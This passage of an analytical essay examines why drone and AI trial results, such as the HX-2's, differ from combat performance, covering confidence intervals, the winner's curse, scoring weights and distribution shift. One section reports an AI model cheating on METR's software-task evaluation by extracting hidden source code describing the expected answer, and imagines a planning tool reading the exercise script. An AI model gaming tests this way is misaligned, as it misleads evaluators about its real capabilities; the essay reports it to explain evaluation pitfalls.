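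The HX-2 is the only drone in the German competition with published hit counts from both trials and combat. In December 2024, Helsing told Janes that the onboard AI "ensures the HX-2 is immune to electronic warfare", because the drone could keep going without its data link. In January 2026, the company claimed hit rates at or very close to 100 per cent in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya (Helsing, 2026).

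On the Ukrainian front line, the HX-2 reached its target in only five of 14 missions (36 per cent). At that rate, a brigade would use almost three drones for every target it reached, compared with about one at the rate Helsing claimed. The mission figures come from internal German defence ministry information seen by Politico, whose article is reproduced in full in ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026).

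| Event | HX-2 result | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Munster, Germany, October 2025 | 17 hits in 17 launches | Press reports of a secret trial |
| Altmark, Germany, December 2025 | Direct hits, over 90 per cent reported for the trial | Bundeswehr |
| Front line in Ukraine, reported January 2026 | 5 of 14 missions | Data seen by Politico |
| Pabradė, Lithuania, reported June 2026 | 15 of 17 drones | Axios, confirmed by Helsing |
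| Front line in Ukraine, later report | About 80 per cent | Soldiers in a state media film |
| Meppen, Germany, November 2026 | Passed, no count published | German procurement agency |

Helsing replied that Ukrainian troops had used only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s at the front, too few for reliable conclusions, and that lower hit rates in combat are not unusual. Fourteen missions are too few to tell whether the true hit rate was 30 or 50 per cent, but they are enough to make the trial rate very doubtful in those conditions. A drone with a true hit rate of 90 per cent would score five or fewer hits in only about one of every 800,000 sets of 14 independent flights.

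According to the ministry's information, most failures came from technical problems: unstable video transmission, limits in acquiring targets and rigid sensor systems. The data therefore do not support blaming jamming for most of the losses. However, jamming can also make video unstable, so the two causes may be hard to separate in practice.

The drones used in combat may also have differed from those tested. According to a Bloomberg report on an internal German military presentation dated 20 November 2025, some HX-2s failed to take off at the front, and some lacked the AI components for terminal guidance, navigation during the flight and visual target acquisition. The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues* relays this account and includes a note that Helsing disputes it. Launch catapults also broke down, according to UAS Vision's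 *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks*. If some drones did lack these components, Ukrainian soldiers were not flying the version that had hit 17 times out of 17, and part of the fall in performance comes from that difference. It is also unclear from the documents seen by Politico whether Germany was buying the tested version.

Helsing said it did not know of the presentation and denied a high rate of failed take-offs. It also said that more than six Ukrainian units wanted the HX-2, and that the unit that had tested it at the front had asked for over 1,000 more. The company told Kyiv Post it was confident that test performance would "translate well into high hit rates on the battlefield", even under electronic warfare. A drone that often misses can still be worth requesting if it costs less than the alternatives or reaches targets they cannot. Germany was paying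 for the HX-2, so requests for it are weaker evidence than orders on which a unit spends its own points.

Later reports favour Helsing. At Project Flytrap, a US Army exercise in Lithuania, 17 HX-2s made 15 successful engagements and two near misses, as Axios reported and Helsing confirmed to UNITED24 Media. Soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade said that about 80 per cent of their HX-2s hit, according to DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*, which describes a UNITED24 film. Helsing may have fixed the early faults. But the soldiers gave only a rough percentage, without the number of launches, and UNITED24, a state outlet, chose which unit to film. The early and late figures from the front are therefore not equally reliable, and neither comes with a description of the jamming the crews faced.

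### What Germany bought and what later tests found

On 25 February 2026 the German parliament's budget committee approved two contracts of about €270 million each. They covered 4,300 HX-2s and 2,200 Virtus drones, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*. The committee capped purchases at €1 billion per manufacturer and required its renewed approval for anything further.

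Helsing and Stark got the same amount of money despite very different results in October. Bloomberg reported that one reason was that the ministry did not want to rely on a single supplier. Two officials also told Politico that the ministry was taking the Ukrainian data into account. The ministry may have judged that both companies were good enough after December and that a second production line mattered more than a few percentage points in hit rate.

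Less than two months later, on 15 April, the committee approved a third purchase of loitering munitions, this time Rheinmetall's FV-014, according to Janes (2026). German media put the first firm order at almost €300 million and the ceiling at almost €2.4 billion, according to *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army's Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract* (2026). Rheinmetall had no working demonstrator in 2025, which delayed its contract but did not prevent it.

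The contracts commit Germany to less than these sums. Parliament allows the ministry to buy series-produced drones only after they pass qualification, the official process of proving that they are safe and work as required. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) cites a November report by hartpunkt that firm orders had until then covered only the munitions needed for that process. STARK (2026) also says that delivery of "several thousand" systems depends on successful qualification. The 2025 trials therefore determined which companies could try to qualify, but most of the money depends on later tests.

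The first of those results are favourable. Virtus completed live-warhead tests at the end of August 2026 and the HX-2 in mid-November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). Engineers from the Bundeswehr's weapons test centre at Meppen did much of the work. They checked that the drones reliably hit their targets and that the warheads went off properly, according to a procurement agency press text that CPM Defence Network published as *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026). Virtus, which had missed all its targets the previous autumn, finished testing before the HX-2, though this may only reflect the range's timetable.

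UA.News, citing Defense News, noted in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests* (2026) that the agency did not disclose the number of launches or the success rates. The agency also said nothing about jamming. The tests support the December result that both drones can hit a target on a German range, but they give little evidence of whether the drones could do so in the conditions where the HX-2 had problems in Ukraine. Qualification was still running in November, and the first brigade due to receive the drones, which is stationed in Lithuania, will not have them before 2027.

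### Predator in 2001

The American Predator, an unmanned aircraft that General Atomics built to send back live video, has a much longer record. It first flew in 1994. The Department of Defense tried it in an Advanced Concept Technology Demonstration, a short programme in which troops use a nearly finished product before formal testing. The demonstration went well enough for the Air Force to buy the aircraft and deploy it. By 1998 the Air Force had received five systems, each with several aircraft and a ground station, and was operating one from Hungary. It flew Predators over Kosovo in 1999.

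The Predator's initial operational test did not take place until October 2000. Planners intended it to cover important areas that the demonstration had not assessed. A year later Thomas Christie, the director of DOT&E, concluded that the aircraft was "not operationally effective or suitable", as reported in Aviation Week's *Predator 'not suitable,' says Pentagon tester; DOD officials defend program*. His office's report listed poor accuracy in locating targets among the reasons, as quoted in CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*. The Predator could not take off in rain, snow, ice, fog or frost, according to AccessWDUN (2002). Its pictures could be poor from high altitude, so crews had to fly lower, where the slow aircraft was an easy target.

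In November 2001, weeks after the report, the CIA used a Predator armed with Hellfire missiles in an attack near Kabul that helped destroy a compound of al-Qaida's leaders. AccessWDUN reported that the next budget request included $158 million to buy 22 more Predators and upgrade existing ones.

People who favour fast buying can point out that the United States had the Predator in Afghanistan only because it had not waited for a favourable test report. DOT&E's verdict would also have been a poor guide to the weapon's value, because the office had tested an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft. Engineers first launched a Hellfire from a Predator in 2001, after the operational test, so the testers had never assessed the capability used in the strike that made the aircraft famous.

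The faults they reported were nevertheless real and continued in wartime. One in eight of the Air Force's Predators crashed in the six months before February 2002. About 20 had been lost since the programme began, most of them over enemy territory, an Air Force official told Air & Space Forces Magazine for *The Little Predator That Could*. Commanders could accept such losses because no pilot was on board and the Taliban had few weapons that could reach the aircraft. The same weaknesses would have mattered much more against a stronger air defence.

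DOT&E and the commanders also judged the Predator by different standards. Testers measured it against the military's stated requirements, while commanders compared it with having no aircraft that could watch one place for most of a day. A product can fall short of its requirements and still be much better than the alternative. Christie thought testing was at least as important after the war began. In the *Director's Introduction* to DOT&E's annual report for 2001, he wrote that events since 11 September had again confirmed the importance of fielding effective and suitable weapons.

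The Predator's larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, did better. After its operational test, DOT&E (2011) judged it suitable, and effective at striking targets, though the test had not assessed its role in hunting for them. By then, General Atomics had years of combat experience to learn from, as well as the test reports.

### Why the public cases mislead

Of the drones discussed here, only the HX-2 has published hit counts from both trials and combat, and the versions used in each may have differed. The Predator has a test verdict and a combat record, but they share no common measure. Virtus has been through trials and later tests but has no public hit count from combat. Rankings changed between the two American Gauntlets, but both were competitions, and their rules differed.

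Companies announce good trials, so published trial figures are too high on average. Combat figures often come from leaks, as with the HX-2, and officials have more reason to leak a disappointment than a success. Both make the drop from trial to combat look larger than it usually is. Companies and governments at war also publicise their successes at the front, which has the opposite effect.

Testers judged the Predator harshly, but it is famous because it turned out to be useful. Few people remember the products that were judged as harshly and deserved it, so the well-known cases make critical testers look wrong more often than they were. Products that fail early trials also seldom reach combat, so nobody learns which of them would have done well there.

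DOT&E's reports are less selective, because the law requires them for major programmes whether the results are good or bad. In fiscal year 2004 the office reported on 14 systems that had been through years of development. It found two not effective and seven not suitable, mainly because of poor reliability, and added that more systems were being fielded even though tests had found them unsuitable. These reports compare a system with its requirements and give no trial score to compare with the later result.

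Buyers should therefore expect a lower hit rate in combat than the one a supplier publishes, but too few cases are public to estimate how much lower.

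## What a limited number of runs can show

Chance accounts for part of any difference between trial results and later performance. A drone that hits its target on 80 per cent of flights in the long run will hit on every flight in about one in nine ten-flight trials, the same result a perfect drone would produce. More runs make such luck less likely. A buyer who knows the number of runs can also work out how far the true hit rate may be from the observed one.

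### Eighteen hits in 20 flights

Suppose a drone hits its target on 18 of 20 flights, or 90 per cent. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range of true hit rates that fit this result reasonably well. If a buyer repeated the whole trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of those intervals would contain the true rate.

The usual textbook formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which here gives a range of 77 to 103 per cent. No drone can hit more often than it flies, so the formula plainly fails on a sample this small. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend the Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian one for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives the same advice for tests of language models. The two ends of the Wilson interval are

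(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For 18 hits in 20 flights, this gives about 70 to 97 per cent. A brigade that expects to strike 100 targets would need about 103 drones at the upper end of that range and 143 at the lower end.

Helsing's HX-2 drone has three published counts of about this size.

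| HX-2 result | Observed hit rate | 95 per cent Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Munster, 17 of 17 | 100 per cent | 82 to 100 per cent |
| Lithuania, 15 of 17 | 88 per cent | 66 to 97 per cent |
| Front line in Ukraine, 5 of 14 | 36 per cent | 16 to 61 per cent |

Chance could explain why the HX-2 did slightly worse in Lithuania than at Munster, but the interval for the early result in Ukraine is entirely below the intervals for the other two.

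A buyer needs about four times as many runs to halve the width of an interval. Even 72 hits in 80 flights leave a range of 81 to 95 per cent. Larger samples are easier to get for target recognition software, which evaluators can run on recorded images. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that found 264 of the 300 items that people had marked. The Wilson interval for that result is 83.8 to 91.2 per cent.

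Comparing two products takes more runs than many buyers expect. A buyer needs about 200 flights of each drone to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference between one that hits 90 per cent of the time and one that hits 80 per cent. In the first Gauntlet, each company flew about 31, which is enough to distinguish a 90 per cent drone from a 50 per cent one but seldom enough to distinguish close rivals. Computer tests have the same problem. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing language models, a two-point gap is often within the noise even on a benchmark of a few thousand items.

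### Failures that have not happened yet

A record of runs without a fault is weaker evidence than it looks, especially for rare faults. If a fault occurs on a fraction f of runs, the chance that n runs all avoid it is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on f is the value at which a fault-free record would have only a 5 per cent chance. When n is large, this bound is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

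Medical researchers use the shortcut for side effects that no patient in a study has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and warns against treating "no events" as proof that a drug is safe. After 20 flights without a crash, the exact bound is 14 per cent, so a buyer cannot rule out a fault that would bring down one drone in seven.

A buyer who starts from a required reliability can turn the formula round:

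number of clean runs = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(reliability)

A system must complete 299 runs without a failure to show 99 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence. For 99.9 per cent reliability, the number is 2,995, according to the documentation for the free software package *reliability*. Each further nine in the reliability target multiplies the number of runs by about ten.

Such a test also fails many good products. A drone with a true reliability of 99.5 per cent, above the requirement, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. The National Academies' *Combining Information in Practice*, a chapter in a 2004 report on the US Army's Stryker armoured vehicle, gives a similar example. To show that a vehicle averages at least 10,000 miles between failures, the Army could drive three of them 10,000 miles each and require that none break down. Even if the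 true average were 30,000 miles, the vehicles would pass only 37 per cent of the time. The panel concluded that such demonstrations are generally impractical for large, expensive systems.

Allowing a few failures makes the test fairer but longer. Under a guide from the standards body ASTM, planners first set the required reliability and confidence, then use them to work out the number of units to test and the number of failures to permit. To show 99 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence, a buyer needs 299 runs if no failures are permitted and 473 if one is.

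### Eighty flights by eight operators

These formulas assume that runs are independent, meaning that one result doesn't help predict the next. That is rarely true in an exercise. A skilled operator will tend to do well on every flight, and wind on a given afternoon can affect the results of everyone who flies then.

Statisticians measure the similarity with a correlation, r. The correlation is 0 if two flights by the same operator are no more alike than flights by different operators, and 1 if all of an operator's flights turn out the same way. If each operator makes m flights, the buyer should divide the total number of flights by 1 + (m − 1)r to get the equivalent number of independent flights.

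Suppose eight operators make ten flights each and r is 0.2. The divisor is 2.8, so the 80 flights count as about 29 independent ones. If 72 of the 80 hit, the interval widens from 81–95 per cent to about 74–97 per cent.

Extra flights by the same people add little. If the eight operators doubled their flights to 160, they would be worth about 33 independent ones, and no number of flights by these eight could raise that above 40. If 40 operators instead made two flights each, the 80 flights would be worth about 67. Training 40 people takes longer, but ordinary troops will fly the drone after the purchase, so a buyer has good reason to want evidence from many of them.

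The same correction applies to the Sergeant York dispute, in which Army evaluators relied more on 1,200 opportunities to engage aircraft than on the 51 trials. Each trial contributed about 24 of those opportunities, all with the same crews and weather. If r had been 0.2, the 1,200 would have provided as much information as about 218 independent opportunities. That is still far more than 51, so the evaluators' choice was defensible, but their evidence was much weaker than 1,200 independent opportunities would have provided.

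Treating dependent runs as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty in a result. *evalci*, citing Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), reports that standard errors for language model tests can more than triple once analysts allow for repeated attempts at the same item. If the standard error triples, the data are only as precise as a ninth as many independent runs would be.

Buyers seldom know r in advance, and eight operators are too few to estimate it well. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that the textbook confidence interval was unreliable on small samples, even after the standard correction for grouped data. Buyers can try several values of r and see whether their decision changes.

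### Why the winner's score is usually too high

Suppose 25 suppliers bring equally good drones, each with a true score of 70. Weather, operators and luck add noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. The top score will average about 80, because with 25 entrants at least one will probably be very lucky. A buyer who plans on a score of 80 will get about 70 on average, even if neither the drone nor the conditions change.

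Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian explain in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) that choosing the best performer biases its observed score upwards and makes the usual confidence intervals invalid. The bias is smaller when the suppliers' true scores differ. If those scores also varied with a standard deviation of 5, the top observed score would average about 84, and the true score of the drone that earned it would average about 77.

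A repeat round corrects the estimate because the winner's luck does not carry over. If the 25 equal suppliers competed again, the first winner would score 70 on average and have a one in 25 chance of winning again. The buyer should choose a supplier from the first round and estimate its performance from the second round alone, because averaging the two would give about 75 and keep half the error. Choosing a new winner from the second round would bias the estimate upward again.

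The correction matters less if the buyer only needs to choose a drone. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates picking the best option from estimating how good it is, and predicts that simple estimates from all the data will do well at picking. Holding back half the flights for a second round makes the choice less reliable. But a buyer who also has to decide how many drones to order needs the unbiased estimate, so a less reliable choice may be worth accepting.

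Evaluators can correct the estimate without flying again. Zrnic and Fithian adjust the winner's confidence interval according to how strong the selection effect is. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add a controlled amount of randomness to the selection, which makes the bias easier to correct. They report that their method picks winners almost as well as ordinary ranking, but a procurement official might struggle to explain to a losing company why a random number affected the result.

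A clear win can still reflect a real difference between suppliers. In the example with 25 equal suppliers, the gap between first and second place would average about two points. Skycutter won the first Gauntlet by nearly 12 points. Unless the noise was much greater than 5 points, its lead was probably partly real, though its score of 99.3 may still overstate its performance.

Setting aside some of the data also does not help when the analyst's model is wrong. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate on most of the data but badly wrong where data are sparse. In that case, an analyst who looks for the option with the best prediction is led to the sparse region, and none of the predicted benefit is real. A buyer could make the same mistake by fitting a model to hundreds of flights at 3 kilometres and a handful at 15,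 then choosing the drone with the best predicted hit rate at 15.

### How weights and scoring rules pick a winner

Running more flights cannot show how much each part of a score should count. This table shows invented drones' scores for the four things that Inside Unmanned Systems listed as parts of the first Gauntlet's total.

| | Drone A | Drone B | Drone C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missions | 92 | 68 | 74 |
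| Urban missions | 60 | 90 | 72 |
| Operators' evaluation | 70 | 78 | 74 |
| Production capacity | 70 | 60 | 88 |
| **Total, equal weights** | 73.0 | 74.0 | **77.0** |
| **Total, weights of 50, 20, 20 and 10 per cent** | **79.0** | 73.6 | 75.0 |
| **Total, weights of 20, 50, 20 and 10 per cent** | 69.4 | **80.2** | 74.4 |

Drone C ranks first if all missions are weighted equally, A if long-range missions count for half, and B if urban missions count for half. Even perfect measurements would not settle which drone is best, because the weights depend on what the buyer wants. An armoured brigade on open plains and a battalion in a city could reasonably buy different drones based on the same data.

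The published weights can also mislead buyers about what decides the ranking. If operators score every drone between 70 and 75 but long-range mission scores run from 20 to 95, the long-range missions will largely determine the ranking even when both count equally. A buyer can recalculate the ranking under several sensible sets of weights. If the same drone wins each time, the choice of weights matters little.

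Rules about what counts as success can have even larger effects. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

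| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Excluding runs that involved cheating also removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The confidence interval for the standard method has an upper limit of 40 hours, well below both other estimates, because it covers only chance variation under one scoring rule, not the effect of changing the rule.

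In a military trial, an agentic planning tool might similarly find the exercise staff's script on the network and seem to predict the enemy's moves very well. A drone might hit a mock tank by targeting a heater that no real tank would contain. Observers who record only the result would count both as successes. If officials decide how to treat such cases after seeing the scores, they can choose which system wins.

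### Adding earlier tests to exercise data

Exercises produce few runs, so buyers want to add data from earlier tests. Testing of the Stryker, an Army vehicle, shows how much this can help. In *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues studied the Stryker's 2003 tests, which covered about 193,000 developmental miles and 67,000 operational miles. The Army wanted the vehicles to average at least 1,000 miles between system aborts, which are failures serious enough to take a vehicle out of service.

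In the operational test, the commander's version drove 8,494 miles with one abort. The average was therefore 8,494 miles per abort, with a 95 per cent interval of 1,525 to 335,495 miles, but no single vehicle had driven more than about 2,000 miles. In developmental testing, the same version had averaged only about 2,200 miles per abort, and nobody had made major changes to it since.

The analysts combined the two sets of miles in a model that gave each version its own failure rate and assumed that the harsher operational test changed every version's reliability by the same factor. They estimated from the data that the distance between aborts fell by 17 per cent in that test. One form of the model put the commander's version at about 2,660 miles between aborts, with an interval of roughly 1,290 to 5,350. This figure is more believable, and its interval is far narrower. The analysts could also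 estimate the reliability of the medical version, even though it had driven 1,967 miles without an abort.

Combining data can also change whether a system appears to meet a requirement. The infantry version averaged 857 miles in the operational test, below the required 1,000, but about 1,300 miles in the combined analysis. Part of the increase comes from using a different curve to describe the failures. Both intervals include 1,000 miles, so neither result establishes whether the version meets the requirement, but a programme office that wanted it to pass would prefer the combined estimate.

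Buyers can give earlier results less weight than new ones. *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) describes this method alongside the model used for the Stryker. Suppose a drone hits on 45 of 50 developmental flights but only 12 of 20 in an exercise. The exercise alone gives a hit rate of 60 per cent, and pooling all 70 flights gives 81 per cent. If each developmental flight counts for a fifth of an exercise flight, the combined rate is 70 per cent. Analysts can also estimate the weight from the data, which removes one arbitrary choice but takes much more computing.

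Pooling is safest for qualities that depend little on the situation. The National Academies give the example of whether a Stryker fits into a C-130 transport aircraft, for which a loading during training is as informative as one during a test. Effectiveness in combat depends heavily on the mission and the enemy, so the panel thought that results from training missions would not combine easily with those from test missions. Several differences can make it invalid to add hit rates together:

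- The supplier changed the drone or its software between the events, so the earlier flights describe another version.
- The conditions differed, for example because only one event had jamming.
- The organisers defined a hit differently.
- Somebody chose which runs to report, as Ukrainian crews do when they upload their successful attacks.

Combining the HX-2's results at Munster with its early results in Ukraine gives a misleading hit rate of 71 per cent, which does not match the rate in either place.

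When samples are small, a statistical test for differences may miss a real one. If a drone hits ten times out of ten on a range and seven out of ten in an exercise, the usual test does not reject the idea that the true hit rate is the same in both. The panel warned that small samples lead analysts to pool data too readily. That risk may be one reason for the caution that Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman criticise in *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*. They report that nearly every published analysis of a major weapon's reliability uses only the last test phase, typically because it examined the most representative configuration.

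### How the stakes set the sample size

A supplier of cheap drones could fairly object that hundreds of test flights make no sense for a product that soldiers use once. Suppose a buyer orders 2,000 drones to hit 1,800 targets, trusting a hit rate of 90 per cent. If the true rate is 70 per cent, the buyer needs 571 more drones. These would cost about $2.9 million at $5,000 each, or about $1.7 million at the $3,000 the Department of War hopes to pay eventually. Another 300 test flights would use up $1.5 million of drones at the higher price, before the cost of staff and range time. The buyer might reasonably test a few dozen, order a small batch and learn from how it performs.

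The argument weakens as orders grow. With an order of 20,000 drones, the same mistake would cost $29 million, but 300 test flights would cost no more than for a smaller order.

It fails for faults that kill friendly troops or civilians, because a replacement does not repair the harm. For these, the number of expected uses and the number of accidents that the buyer would tolerate determine the sample:

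clean runs needed ≈ 3 × expected uses ÷ tolerable accidents

The tolerable rates below are illustrations. The last column assumes 95 per cent confidence and no failures.

| Failure | Tolerable rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap drone misses its target | 3 in 10 | 9 |
| A drone fails to take off | 1 in 20 | 59 |
| A warhead explodes close to the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Software marks a friendly vehicle as hostile | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

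The first three failures could all happen to the same drone, so even a cheap drone needs more than light testing in some respects. Drones in the second Gauntlet flew about 81 sorties per model. Even if a model had no dangerous accidents in 81 sorties, its true rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent, or about 290 accidents in an order of 8,000.

Buyers can also choose how confident they want to be in the result. Showing 99 per cent reliability takes 161 runs without a failure at 80 per cent confidence, and 459 at 99 per cent confidence. For a drone that the buyer can replace within a month, 80 per cent confidence may be enough.

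No exercise will provide 30,000 target decisions under realistic conditions. Evaluators can run recognition software on that many recorded images, but thousands of frames from one flight are so closely related that they may be worth only a few independent tests. The National Academies describe a less rigorous alternative, called reliability assurance, for cases where a full demonstration is impractical. Analysts combine operational and developmental tests, simulation, experience with similar systems and engineering judgement to get enough information for a production decision. The result depends more on the analysts' assumptions, so a mistake in them can matter more than the number of runs.

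A very strict requirement can also do harm, because troops will keep using their current method while the software is tested. If a human staff marks a friendly vehicle as hostile once in 1,000 decisions, software that makes no such mistake in about 3,000 comparable and independent decisions is probably safer. Waiting for 30,000 decisions would keep the more dangerous method in use. A buyer can make this argument only if it knows how often the staff makes the mistake now.

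## Why AI performance in an exercise may not hold elsewhere

Larger samples reduce the influence of luck, but they do not make an exercise more like war. Suppose an army tests two attack drones. System A hits on 95 per cent of runs when the radio link is clear and 60 per cent when someone jams it. System B hits on 85 per cent of clear runs and 80 per cent of jammed ones. The exercise staff jam only one run in ten, because jamming disrupts everyone else's radios too, while at the front the enemy jams seven in ten. System A would therefore hit more often in the exercise, by 91.5 per cent to 84.5, but less often at the front, by 70.5 per cent to 81.5.

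| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate on clear runs | 95 per cent | 85 per cent |
| Hit rate on jammed runs | 60 per cent | 80 per cent |
| **Overall in the exercise (90 per cent clear)** | **91.5 per cent** | 84.5 per cent |
| **Overall at the front (30 per cent clear)** | 70.5 per cent | **81.5 per cent** |

System A wins the exercise by 7 points, but B would do better at the front by 11, although neither drone has changed. Each overall figure is an average that depends on how often each condition occurs:

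overall hit rate = (share of clear runs × clear hit rate) + (share of jammed runs × jammed hit rate)

Drone A does better than drone B only when more than two-thirds of runs are clear. After 10,000 runs with the exercise's mix of conditions, the buyer would know A's hit rate to within about half a percentage point but would still choose the wrong drone for the front.

If observers noted which runs the staff jammed, the buyer could recalculate the totals for the share of jammed runs expected in combat. But 100 runs of each drone would include only ten jammed ones. If A hit on six of those and B on eight, the 95 per cent intervals would be about 31 to 83 per cent and 49 to 94 per cent, which overlap too much for the buyer to tell which drone is better under jamming. The recalculated totals would also hold only if the enemy's jammers were no stronger than the ones in the exercise.

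Jamming that is rare in the exercise but common at the front is an example of distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several forms of shift. In the usual notation, x is what the sensor records, y is the correct label, and p is how often something occurs.

- In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but the correct label for any given x does not. A tank in snow is still a tank, but the software may have seen few pictures of snow.
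- In a label shift, p(y) changes but each type of object looks the same as before. The front may have many more trucks and fewer tanks than the exercise had.
- In a concept shift, the meaning of a label changes. New rules might count an armed pickup truck as a military vehicle.

A label shift, meaning a change in how common each type of object is, can make software's flags much less reliable even if it recognises each object as well as before. Suppose it flags 95 per cent of tanks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other vehicles. On a range where half the vehicles are tanks, 95 per cent of its flags are correct, but on a road where one vehicle in 20 is a tank, only half are. Organisers put many targets on a range to make good use of the day, so the flags look more reliable there than they would be on an ordinary road.

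### New places and new viewing angles

The reversal in the drone example also happens with real software. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) compared 35 versions of software that finds landmines in ordinary colour photographs in *SULAND_v2*. They trained every version on pictures of dummy mines in Italy, then tested it on other Italian pictures and on pictures from the United States. They scored each version from 0 to 1, combining the share of mines found with the share of detections that were correct.

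YOLOv12-Small had the highest score on the Italian pictures, 0.908, but scored 0.470 on the American ones, where it found 40 per cent of the mines. RF-DETR-Large scored 0.880 on the Italian pictures and had the highest score on the American ones, 0.799, finding 68 per cent of the mines there. All the versions whose scores Lekhak and colleagues compared did worse on the American pictures, and larger models did not consistently handle the change better.

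The American pictures also differed in slope, camera angle, distance and the appearance of the mines, so the drop cannot be blamed on terrain alone. Apparent failures can also be scoring mistakes. In the original data set, someone had swapped the labels of the two mine types in the American pictures. Correcting the labels alone raised the average score of one family of detectors from about 10 to 35 per cent.

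One reason for such failures is that a model may learn to recognise the surroundings instead of the object. Shaya (2026) tested this in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, using pictures from synthetic aperture radar, which can image the ground at night and through cloud. A neural network correctly named the vehicle in 99.1 per cent of pictures from a standard set covering ten military vehicles. Shaya then blanked out the centre of every picture, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, and trained a network on what remained. Using the ground alone, that network still named the missing vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

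Another experiment used 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. A network trained on two of the scenes scored 96.8 per cent on new pictures from those scenes but 22.8 per cent on pictures from the other three. When Shaya hid most of the background in both training and testing, the score in the other three scenes rose to 30.8 per cent. The background had therefore contributed to the errors, but hiding most of it recovered only a small part of the loss. A model that other researchers had already trained on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem either.

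If a supplier has trained its software on pictures from the range where the trial takes place, a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the range. Evaluators would not detect this by repeating the trial there, and two suppliers' systems with the same score could rely on the background in the pictures to very different degrees.

Height also matters, because a drone that flies higher sees a vehicle from a steeper angle. When Shaya tested networks on pictures taken 15 degrees away from the nearest angle in their training pictures, they averaged 57 per cent. The average fell to 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of training pictures over more angles did not help.

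Accuracy can drop even further for new vehicle types. In one test at a 45-degree gap, the network recognised vehicles 22.4 per cent of the time when it had no training pictures of any type from that angle. When Shaya supplied such pictures for most types but not for a few, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0 per cent, because the network mostly misclassified them as types it had been trained on from that angle. An army is likely to have good pictures of older enemy vehicles but few of the newest, and an exercise that uses only familiar vehicles would not reveal the problem.

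These figures come from public research data, and a military supplier with more varied pictures should lose less performance. They therefore show how large a drop can be, but don't predict the drop for any product on sale. Developers expect to retrain software when they move it to a new region. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) gives the example of an Air Force weather tool, adapted from a civil aviation model, that needed retraining to work in other parts of the world. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and Bastian, 2025) provides simulated aerial pictures in six weather conditions, with a baseline detector for each, to help researchers study how weather affects image recognition.

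A buyer cannot count on software to lower its stated confidence in unfamiliar conditions, and a unit at the front often has no better check than the software's outputs. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) examines ways to estimate a radar detector's accuracy from its own outputs when nobody knows the correct answers. One common group of these methods tends to overestimate accuracy when the data differ from the training data. The paper proposes a more cautious method, which compares the outputs with the mix of labels in the training data.

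### An enemy who reacts

In the drone example, the enemy jammed seven runs in ten whichever drone the army bought. A real enemy would react to the purchase. If it could jam every run, drone A would hit 60 per cent of the time and drone B 80 per cent. Against such an enemy, the buyer should compare the drones' results in the worst conditions the enemy could create. An exercise average weights those conditions only by how often the exercise staff chose to include them.

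The opposing force in a large exercise has some freedom, as it did in the trials of the US Army's new command system. But it must follow safety rules and usually has to keep to a scenario that lets the other side practise what it planned to. It also has only days to study a new product. An enemy in a long war can collect wreckage, try one countermeasure after another and keep the one that works.

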